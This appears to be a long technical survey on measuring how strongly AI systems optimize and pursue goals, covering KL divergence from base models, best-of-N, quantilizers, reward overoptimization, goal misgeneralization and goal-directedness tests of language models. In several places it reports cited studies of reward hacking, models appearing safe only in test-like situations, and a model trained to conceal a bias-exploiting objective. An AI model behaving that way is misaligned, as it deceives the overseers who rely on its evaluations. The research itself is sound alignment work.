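| N | KL from the base model | Average tail score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 3.01 |
| 32 | 3.60 | 5.86 |
| 1,024 | 8.56 | 10.83 |
| 60,000 | 14.43 | 16.71 |

For large N, the gap settles at about 2.28 bits. Part of it is the 1.44 bits that a random draw scores on the tail measure but not on KL. The rest arises because a lucky draw can score higher on the tail measure than on KL. Best-of-1,024 sometimes draws an answer that only one in a million base-model answers would match, which scores about 20 bits on the tail measure. But no answer can become more than 1,024 times as likely as it was under the base model, so the logarithm that KL averages never exceeds 10 bits.

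Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula is only an upper bound, although researchers often use it as if it were exact. If a model has two equally likely answers and one is better, the true divergence never exceeds 1 bit, but the formula's value grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when every answer is so improbable that the N samples are unlikely to contain a repeat.

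The task with a success rate of 1/1000 shows the same effect. When the reward depends only on success, best-of-1,024 sampling succeeds 64% of the time and is 5.45 bits from the base model, compared with 8.56 bits in the table.

### Quantilizers and the cost of a bad goal

A baseline known to be fairly safe can also limit the harm an optimizer does. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor used this idea in a 2016 paper on quantilizers. A q-quantilizer ranks the possible actions by expected utility, takes the top fraction q of the baseline's probability, and picks an action from that part at random, in proportion to each action's baseline probability. With q = 1/100, it picks from the top 1%.

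An action in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely, and every other action gets a probability of zero (apart from ties at the boundary, which may get a smaller increase). No action therefore has a probability above p(a)/q. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, including costs that the designers forgot to put into the utility function. Then

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ Σ c(a) · p(a)/q = (1/q) × expected cost of the baseline

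A 1/100-quantilizer causes at most 100 times as much harm on average as the baseline, however badly its designers specified the goal. According to *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, no other strategy with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. A strategy that made some action more than 100 times as likely as it is under the baseline would break the bound if only that action were harmful. The best strategy within the bound therefore gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the bound allows, which is what the quantilizer does.

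A quantilizer with q = 1/1024 is exactly 10 bits from its baseline and can multiply the expected cost by at most 2¹⁰. Best-of-N has a similar bound, because it makes no answer more than N times as likely as the baseline does.

The bound is only useful if the baseline rarely causes harm. Suppose the baseline imitates a human operator who causes a disaster in one decision out of a million. A 1/100-quantilizer then causes a disaster in at most one decision out of 10,000. But if a base model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt 1% of the time, the same quantilizer could give one every time. Base models learn from the writing of fraudsters and hackers as well as careful experts, so an observer has to check how often they give dangerous answers to each kind of prompt.

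The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time. If a system quantilizes two decisions separately with q = 1/8, a particular pair of actions can become 64 times as likely, and after 20 decisions a particular sequence can become about 10¹⁸ times as likely. This matters when harm arises from a combination of steps, as in a harmful program whose individual lines are harmless. MIRI lists repeated decisions as a weakness of quantilizers. It also lists cases where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. The baseline's large harms may be acceptable in these cases only because equally large benefits offset them, and a quantilizer with a faulty goal can multiply the harms without keeping the benefits.

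### Does KL measure how much a model has optimized?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the best-known test of KL as a scale. They studied how true quality changes as a model optimizes an imperfect reward. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies and recorded the gold score.

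With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b as constants fitted separately for each method, the gold score followed these curves:

- Best-of-N: R = d · (a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·ln d)

Both curves rise and then fall, because strong optimization starts to exploit the proxy's mistakes. The best-of-N curve returns to its starting level at 4 times the KL at which it peaks, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

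KL therefore worked well as a measure within each method. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL. But reinforcement learning moved much further in KL than best-of-N, both to improve the gold score and before the score began to fall. Gao and colleagues found the two methods much more alike when they compared them by proxy score, and concluded that KL should not be used to compare methods. Training can change a model in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without any optimization. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

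Later work has extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the early rise with a theoretical limit. If the true rewards of different answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a model that lies K nats from its reference can gain at most

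σ · √(2K)

For example, best-of-1,024 has a KL divergence of up to 5.93 nats from the base model, so it can gain at most 3.44 standard deviations. With a perfect reward model it gains about 3.25, while exponential tilting reaches 3.44 at the same KL. A variant that draws the number of samples at random comes closer to the ideal than standard best-of-N, with an excess KL of at most 0.007 nats according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025).

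In theory, training with a KL penalty should use KL at least as efficiently as best-of-N. The extra KL in the 2022 experiments probably came from how training proceeds in practice. Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, the proxy score at a given KL improved but the gold score did not.

Aouad and colleagues also found that the amount of data used to train the reward model limits the gain. With M comparisons, the gain grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, so moving further from the reference eventually stops helping. They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold scores. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M fitted almost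 as well as one based on its square root, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

These experiments compared best-of-N with tilting by reweighting a fixed set of sampled answers, without training a model, so they don't show whether today's reinforcement learning still uses more KL divergence than it needs. For rewards like these, the KL divergence from the base model limits how much optimization can have gained, but a large divergence doesn't guarantee any gain.

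### When a tiny KL allows a huge reward

Even the ceiling disappears if rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues split the proxy reward into true utility and an error. They proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, another model can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. If the extreme rewards come from errors, true utility need not improve at all.

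The proof makes a very rare, very large reward slightly more likely. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t², so a reward above a million has probability 10⁻¹². If a model raises this to 1 in 10,000 and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by about 100 or more. The KL divergence is only 0.0025 bits, because the change affects so few outputs. If the chance of a reward above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, the same change would give a KL divergence of about 144 bits.

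Kwa and colleagues proved that relaxing the penalty raises true utility without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and if utility itself is light-tailed and has no upper bound. They acknowledge that errors are probably not independent in practice.

They also tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. One test used 16,000 texts from a chat model, and another searched for token sequences that earned unusually high rewards. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have moved the chat model 19 bits from its starting point and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These results suggest the problem was not serious for those reward models, but it could still be serious for others.

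The tails also depend on the numbers attached to outcomes, not only on their order. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, made a reward heavy-tailed by raising its absolute value to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so best-of-N picks the same answers and every tail score stays the same. However, the optimum of training with a KL penalty changes.

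In their experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the KL penalty gave unstable results under these rewards, and penalties based on Rényi divergence worked better. This family of measures gives more weight to outputs that have become many times as likely, and an observer chooses how much weight by setting a number called the order. KL is the limit at order 1. At infinite order, the measure depends only on the largest factor by which any output's probability has increased, and a quantilizer limits that factor to 1/q.

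Zhang and colleagues proved that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits the average reward for many heavy-tailed distributions, though not for those with tails as heavy as 1/t². They created the heavy tails deliberately and note that common reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Their results are good evidence that KL divergence can miss rare, extreme changes, but using Rényi divergence instead requires an observer to choose its order.

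### Which base model, and under what conditions?

Training produces a series of checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, and any of them could be the baseline. Researchers often choose one that is already well trained. Gao and colleagues used models trained on human demonstrations, Kwa and colleagues used a chat model, and Aouad and colleagues used a model trained to follow instructions. These are sensible baselines for studying the next stage of training, but divergences measured from them leave out everything the earlier stages did.

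A checkpoint alone doesn't fix the baseline either, because its success rate depends on how one runs it. Suppose a tuned agent completes a task 90% of the time. The table gives the agent's average tail score against the same base model run in different ways, using invented success rates for the base model. A failure scores zero, so each average is 0.9 times the score of a success.

| How the base model runs | Success rate | Score of the tuned agent in bits |
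|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 1/1000 | 8.97 |
| With solved examples in the prompt | 1/20 | 3.89 |
| With the agent's tools | 30% | 1.56 |
| With tools and the best of five attempts | 83% | 0.24 |

The agent is the same in every row. Its score of 8.97 bits against the bare base model includes the effects of the tools, the prompt and the training, while its score of 1.56 bits against the base model with tools is closer to the effect of training alone. Testing both models under identical conditions can understate the base model's ability. Because it has learned to continue documents, it may respond to an instruction by writing more instructions, even if it could do the task after a few solved examples.

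Temperature controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. At temperature 1, the model follows its learned probabilities. Lower values favour the most likely tokens, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. Suppose a solution needs ten correct choices, each between two tokens, and the base model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 each time. Its success rate is 11% at temperature 1 and 55% at temperature 0.5. An agent that always succeeds therefore scores 3.2 bits if the baseline is the model at temperature 1, and 0.9 bits if it is the model at 0.5. At temperature 0 the base model always succeeds and the agent scores zero. But if the base model slightly favours the wrong token at even one step, it always fails at temperature 0, and the agent's score is infinite.

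### Counting words or counting results

The KL divergence between two language models normally compares their probabilities for whole texts, and equals the sum of the expected differences at each token. It therefore counts changes in wording as well as changes in results. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) criticizes KL for treating all such changes alike, and notes that models often exploit flaws in their reward even under strict KL limits.

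Suppose the tuned agent also begins every report, successful or not, with a phrase that the base model uses once in a million reports. The phrase adds 19.9 bits to the divergence measured over texts. If nothing else about the wording changes, that divergence is 28.4 bits, while the divergence measured over success and failure is still 8.50 bits.

We can separate the two by grouping texts according to their outcome:

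KL over texts = KL over outcomes + average KL over texts with the same outcome

The last term is never negative, so grouping never increases the divergence. The term is zero for the ideal tilted model when only success is rewarded, because tilting keeps the relative probabilities of all successful texts. Real training, however, may change the wording a great deal.

An observer usually cares about outcomes, but counting outcomes instead of texts gives up two advantages of the base model. The observer has to choose an outcome space again, and can no longer read the probability of a success directly off the model. The model gives each text an exact probability, but that probability depends on the wording, and many different texts may succeed. The observer therefore has to estimate their total probability, usually by running the model many times, which makes rare successes as hard to measure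 as rare tidy rooms. If the base model fails 1,000 times in a row, the observer can say with 95% confidence only that the 90% agent scores at least about 7.5 bits.

### A baseline that already pursues goals

A more basic difference between the base model and the room without the robot is that the base model has learned from people who were trying to prove theorems, win chess games, sell cars and talk their way out of trouble, and it can continue their work. Given the opening moves of a game between strong players, it may suggest moves that help win the game. The baseline therefore already contains some of the optimization an observer may want to measure, as does a baseline of what a competent person would do.

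This is no problem when measuring what the further training added, but it matters more when measuring how strongly the finished system pushes towards a goal. Suppose two companies each release an agent that succeeds 90% of the time under the same conditions. If one company's base model succeeded once in 1,000 attempts and the other's half the time, the agents score 8.97 and 0.90 bits, although they are equally likely to reach the goal. The agent built on the better base model scores lower because more of its skill came from pretraining.

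The baseline could instead be the network before pretraining, when its parameters are still random, or random actions, as in a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. But an untrained network produces meaningless strings of tokens, so the agent would also get credit for spelling, grammar and every fact it knows. Using a base model as the baseline removes most of that credit, but it also removes credit for any pursuit of goals that the model learned from human writing.

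## Can an AI system's goal and test conditions be fixed without arbitrary choices?

A base model can serve as the baseline for an AI system, but an observer still needs an ordering of outcomes and, to measure robustness, a set of disturbances. The reward function that developers choose for training gives one possible ordering, but the trained system may not follow it outside the situations that training covered. A network can learn a different goal that earns the same reward in those situations, and keep pursuing it elsewhere.

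### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put coins in random places, the agent generally ignored them and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

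*CoinRun* (2023) reports that in a later version of the experiment, a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The gap may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

To see what this does to a score, suppose that random button presses reach the end of a level one time in 1,024 and a moved coin one time in 8. Suppose also that the trained agent reaches the end in 90% of levels, and that a level continues after the agent touches a coin. The agent's average tail scores, in bits, are then:

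| Ordering | Coin at the end | Coin moved |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the coin is better | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Reaching the end is better | 9.0 | 9.0 |

The two orderings give the same score as long as the coin stays in place. If we use the baseline agent's 55.50% instead of random presses, the score for moved coins falls to 0.50 bits, barely more than the 0.47 bits the baseline agent would average. The agent is also robust in Flint's sense if the target set is "at the end of the level", but fragile if it is "at the coin".

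Small changes to training can change the learned goal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the agent much better at finding moved coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to learn to find them anywhere.

Sometimes the reward fits two goals equally well. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, which didn't determine whether colour or shape mattered. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

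New tests can rule out particular goals. For example, the CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, but further experiments favoured "move right". Many other goals would still fit its behaviour, so the researchers' formal definition, like Orseau's method, gives each possible reward function a prior weight, which the observer has to choose.

The goals that agents learn are at least partly predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a certain colour and shape in mazes, then offered them 276 different pairs of objects. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Most of the agents had trained on two goals in turn, and preferences from the first stage often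 survived the second. An observer who takes the latest reward function as the agent's preference ordering will miss these earlier preferences.

### The same data, different values

Language models show the same ambiguity. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a base model on documents that gave different reasons for liking certain cheeses. One set explained the preferences by affordability, and the other by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy came to prefer cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second favoured pro-American positions on political questions. An observer could not have determined from the conversations alone which ordering to use.

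In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), agents navigated text versions of small grid worlds, where they could see one reward but not the designers' safety objective. The agents scored well on the visible reward and worse on the hidden objective, and reinforcement learning widened the gap. The choice between ranking outcomes by the reward and ranking them by the safety objective therefore matters more after training than before.

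A model might also learn to pursue the approval of whatever grades it. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that such a model behaves exactly like one with the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore train a model on synthetic documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is similar to moving the coin, but it leaves the environment unchanged.

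### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes to measure how well a goal predicts what a system does. It starts from a causal Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables with arrows pointing to it.

In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right, each with probability 1/2. The mouse observes the cheese's position (S) and makes a move (D), which determines whether it gets the cheese (T). The observer treats D as a decision and supposes it serves a utility function of T, such as +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.

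This doesn't yet predict the mouse's behaviour, because a mouse can pursue cheese well or badly. For each expected utility the mouse could achieve, the measure takes the policy with the highest entropy, which assumes as little as possible beyond that level of success. With a single decision, these policies have the form

π′(d | s) ∝ e^(β × expected utility of d in s)

At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and at large β it nearly always goes for the cheese. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, takes the policy π′ that best predicts the actual policy π and compares it with a uniform random policy:

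MEG(π) = max over π′ of E_π[Σ (ln π′(d | s) − ln(1/n))]

The sum covers all the decisions, and n is the number of actions available at each. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 80%. The prediction's average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a uniform guess, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats (0.28 bits). A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

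For a single decision, we can rewrite the formula as

MEG(π) = KL(π‖uniform) − smallest KL(π‖π′)

The first term is how far the behaviour departs from chance, and the second is the part of that departure the goal can't explain. MEG therefore depends on the goal, unlike plain KL divergence. A mouse that always avoids the cheese still gets the full 1 bit, because negative values of β predict its behaviour perfectly. The paper suggests giving worse-than-random policies a negative score if this result seems wrong.

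The baseline here is the uniform policy, so the score depends on which actions are listed as possible. Suppose the observer adds two actions that never lead to cheese and that the mouse never takes. The 80% mouse's score then rises from 0.19 to 0.67 nats, because a random mouse would now get the cheese only a quarter of the time.

If the observer doesn't know the utility function, MEG takes the highest score over a class of them, such as all utility functions of chosen target variables. For the mouse, this leaves only three to try (wanting cheese, wanting no cheese and not caring), since adding a constant or changing the unit makes no difference. The paper also proves that if a system's decisions affect a distant outcome only through certain intermediate variables, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. An observer can therefore look for evidence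 of goal-directedness in the intermediate variables without waiting for the distant outcome.

The experiments used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where wind sometimes blows the agent towards a cliff. They compared MEG for the environment's own reward with MEG for the best utility function that a small neural network could find. Some policies took a random action a certain share of the time, while others were optimal for goal regions of different sizes.

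| Policy | Environment's reward | Best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% random actions | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 50% random actions | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random actions | 0.008 | 0.09 |
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Goal-directedness fell as behaviour became more random, as one would hope. But with 10% random actions, the score changed tenfold depending on whether the given reward or the best-fitting one was used. With a larger goal region, the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the real one did. The search for a utility function gives only a lower bound, which is why its score of 34.3 can be below the 37.8 for the known reward.

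Like Kosoy's measure, MEG needs a way to exclude the goal of doing exactly what the system does. The paper therefore advises against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. The observer must choose target variables outside the system's actions, and may miss a goal that involves other variables.

### No cheese, and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard's argument against objective measures includes several examples aimed at MEG. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so wandering at random does as well as any other policy. Proposition 3.3 of *Measuring Goal-Directedness* answers this example. If a system can't influence a utility function, every policy has the same expected utility, so the highest-entropy policy is the uniform one. That policy predicts the system's actions no better than chance, so MEG is zero.

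Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This is true but is a weak objection, because a zero only means that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal. A more serious problem is that a mouse searching hard for missing cheese gets the same zero as a sleeping one. An observer would have to put some cheese in the grid to tell them apart.

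Their next example replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The proposition doesn't strictly apply if the mouse's moves affect its path to the hole, but the proof still works as long as only the final outcome counts. If arriving sooner is better, the moves matter, and a mouse that runs straight for the hole can score highly. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the verdict depends on how the observer formalizes the goal.

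Proposition 3.3 doesn't help decide how finely to specify a goal. An observer can add a condition to any goal, such as changing "get the cheese" to "get the cheese before dark". If it never gets dark in the test, every policy has the same utility under both goals and therefore the same MEG, just as with "reach the coin" and "reach the end" in CoinRun's training levels. A new environment can distinguish the two goals, but an observer can always think of another condition that makes no difference there.

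Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid. Each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, and the observer has to decide whether they are cooperating or competing. Under the original measure, the second mouse could count as part of the surroundings, but only if its policy stays fixed.

### Separating effort from ability

A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may be half-hearted, or it may just have a poor sense of smell. MEG can't tell which. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's result with the best it could do with its own abilities:

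GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result with the model's abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

The tests used virtual blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. In one task, it had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. In others, it had to build two towers of nearly equal height. To estimate a model's abilities, the researchers tested skills such as measuring and planning separately, then simulated 10,000 attempts with the same error rates. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

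Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, which is a score of 1. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then proceeded after measuring each one once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored closest to 1.

Everitt and colleagues take the preference ordering from the prompt, such as "taller is better". They acknowledge that developers may also have trained the models to be brief, which conflicts with careful measuring. Suppose a model reaches 16.9 cm with 5 measurements, while full effort would reach 17.4 cm with 40. If we subtract 0.02 cm for each measurement, the short attempt scores 16.8 cm and the thorough one 16.6 cm, so the model that seemed to make too little effort made the better choice.

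The baseline is random choice, which represents a model making no use of its abilities. Two blocks chosen at random from five have an average total height of 15 cm. Suppose model A averages 16.9 cm and could reach 17.4, while model B averages 16.5 and could reach 16.8. Model B is ahead, achieving 0.83 of its possible gain over the baseline to A's 0.79. If the baseline is instead a lazy policy that measures a few blocks once and averages 16.2 cm, A is ahead with 0.58 to B's 0.50. Both baselines are reasonable, so a small lead under one of them shouldn't count for much.

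One task introduced disturbances by replacing 20% of actions with random ones and adding irrelevant Wikipedia text 20% of the time. The researchers did this because tests of human goal-directedness also look at how people cope with setbacks and distractions. They also tried different prompts on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with the encouraging prompt it performed well below its estimated best.

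The models' ranking was roughly the same across the four main tasks. It was also mostly the same in two further tests, which counted measurements and checked whether models rebuilt a fallen tower. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on a single task. The estimate of ability is less reliable, because a model that puts as little effort into the separate skill tests as into the main tasks will seem less able than it is, and so score too high.

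### An agent in a grid, and the map inside it

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested whether an agent acts sensibly given what it seems to believe. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal square in 300 grids, with 10 attempts at each. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and in layout from no walls to a full maze.

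In the grid-navigation test, the preference ordering ranks shorter paths to the square named in the prompt higher, and each move is compared with an optimal policy. Accuracy fell from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest, and from 100% without walls to 66.6% in full mazes. Measured against a random baseline, performance could instead be higher in mazes than in open grids. If two of the four possible moves are optimal in an open grid, a perfect agent averages 1 bit per move on the tail measure. In a maze with one optimal move at each step, an agent with 66.6% accuracy averages 1.33 bits.

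The researchers disturbed the task by reflecting, rotating and transposing the grids and by swapping the start with the goal. These changes leave the task equally difficult, so a drop in performance couldn't be due to a lack of ability. They found no significant differences.

Other disturbances did affect the agent. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the agent always succeeded. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. The agent therefore seems robust if the tests only rotate the grid, but easily distracted if they also include useless objects. The preference ordering matters too. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts with the useless key, so the detours hardly count if only arrival matters.

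Next, the researchers trained probes, small networks that predict what is in each square from the model's internal activity. The best reached about 75% accuracy and roughly located the agent and the goal. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the maps decoded by the probes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were correct on the decoded map, so many mistakes may come from an inaccurate map rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

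This figure needs a chance level for comparison. In an open grid with the goal diagonally ahead, two of the four moves are optimal, so about half of all random moves would count as optimal even under a meaningless map. The 37.4% result for full mazes is harder to get by chance, but it also explains fewer of the mistakes.

### Which disturbances should a test include?

Neither of these studies changed the goal partway through a task. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) did, by telling agents to maximize profits for 15 steps and then editing their original instructions so that they had to minimize emissions for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. They were robust to the change of instructions if the target set is high profits, but fragile if it is whatever the current instructions ask for. The researchers edited the instructions without sending a new message,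 so a clear announcement might have had a different effect.

The wording of the instructions also matters. *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier study of goal drift, found that every agent tested drifted from its assigned goal under pressure to pursue another. The amount of drift depended on the competing goal and on how firmly the instructions stated the original one.

Menck and colleagues' advice to weight disturbances by how likely they are also makes sense for AI systems. A company whose agents work for weeks under changing instructions has good reason to test changes of goal but little reason to test rotated grids. Weighting by likelihood makes the choice of tests much less arbitrary for that company, though another user may need a different set. Tests that are easy to recognize can also mislead. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, some language models learned to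 appear safe only in test-like situations.

### Could evidence from inside the system replace the observer's choice?

Without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model of its environment from its behaviour. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that assumes the agent's utility function is known. If the agent does nearly as well as possible under many changes to its environment, its choices reveal an approximate causal model of that environment in almost all cases.

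Internal evidence, such as the decoded maps, could break this tie by giving the observer a separate way to learn the system's beliefs. Identifying the goal this way is harder. Arghal and colleagues trained their probes to find the square that the prompt labels as the goal, and the probes showed that the model represents its location. But a model whose goal was to avoid that square would also have to represent its location.

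Levine adds that a probe may find information that the network doesn't use. Researchers can check this by overwriting part of the network's activity and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Arghal and colleagues' first attempts at this changed the agent's moves only when they altered all the layers at once, so the causal role of the decoded maps remains unclear.

Different parts of a network may also suggest different goals. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future rewards. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different substitutes for the coin, so an observer would have to decide which part defines the agent's goal.

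Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals have a recognizable internal form. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and used a classifier to predict from the weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. They concede that the classifier may be at fault, and goals are probably harder to find in a network's weights than in its activity while it runs. They also argue that a goal can lie partly outside the system, so a mouse may be looking for cheese even if it represents only something yellow.

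Examining a model's internals can still provide evidence of an objective that behavioural tests miss. In a study described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this objective. Simple behavioural tests failed to uncover the objective, but an internal feature related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited those biases. The researchers already knew the objective, and were unsure whether the feature would have helped someone who didn't.

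A model's written reasoning is easier to read but also ambiguous. *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* points out that a model writing about getting a higher reward may have any of several motives. OpenAI's definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that values a grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants approval for some other purpose, such as avoiding modification. The two models would rank outcomes differently once approval no longer served that purpose.

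Better tools may settle more of these cases and so narrow the choice of ordering. But even if researchers could read a system's goal directly from its network, they would still have to choose what to compare its results with and which disturbances it should be able to withstand.
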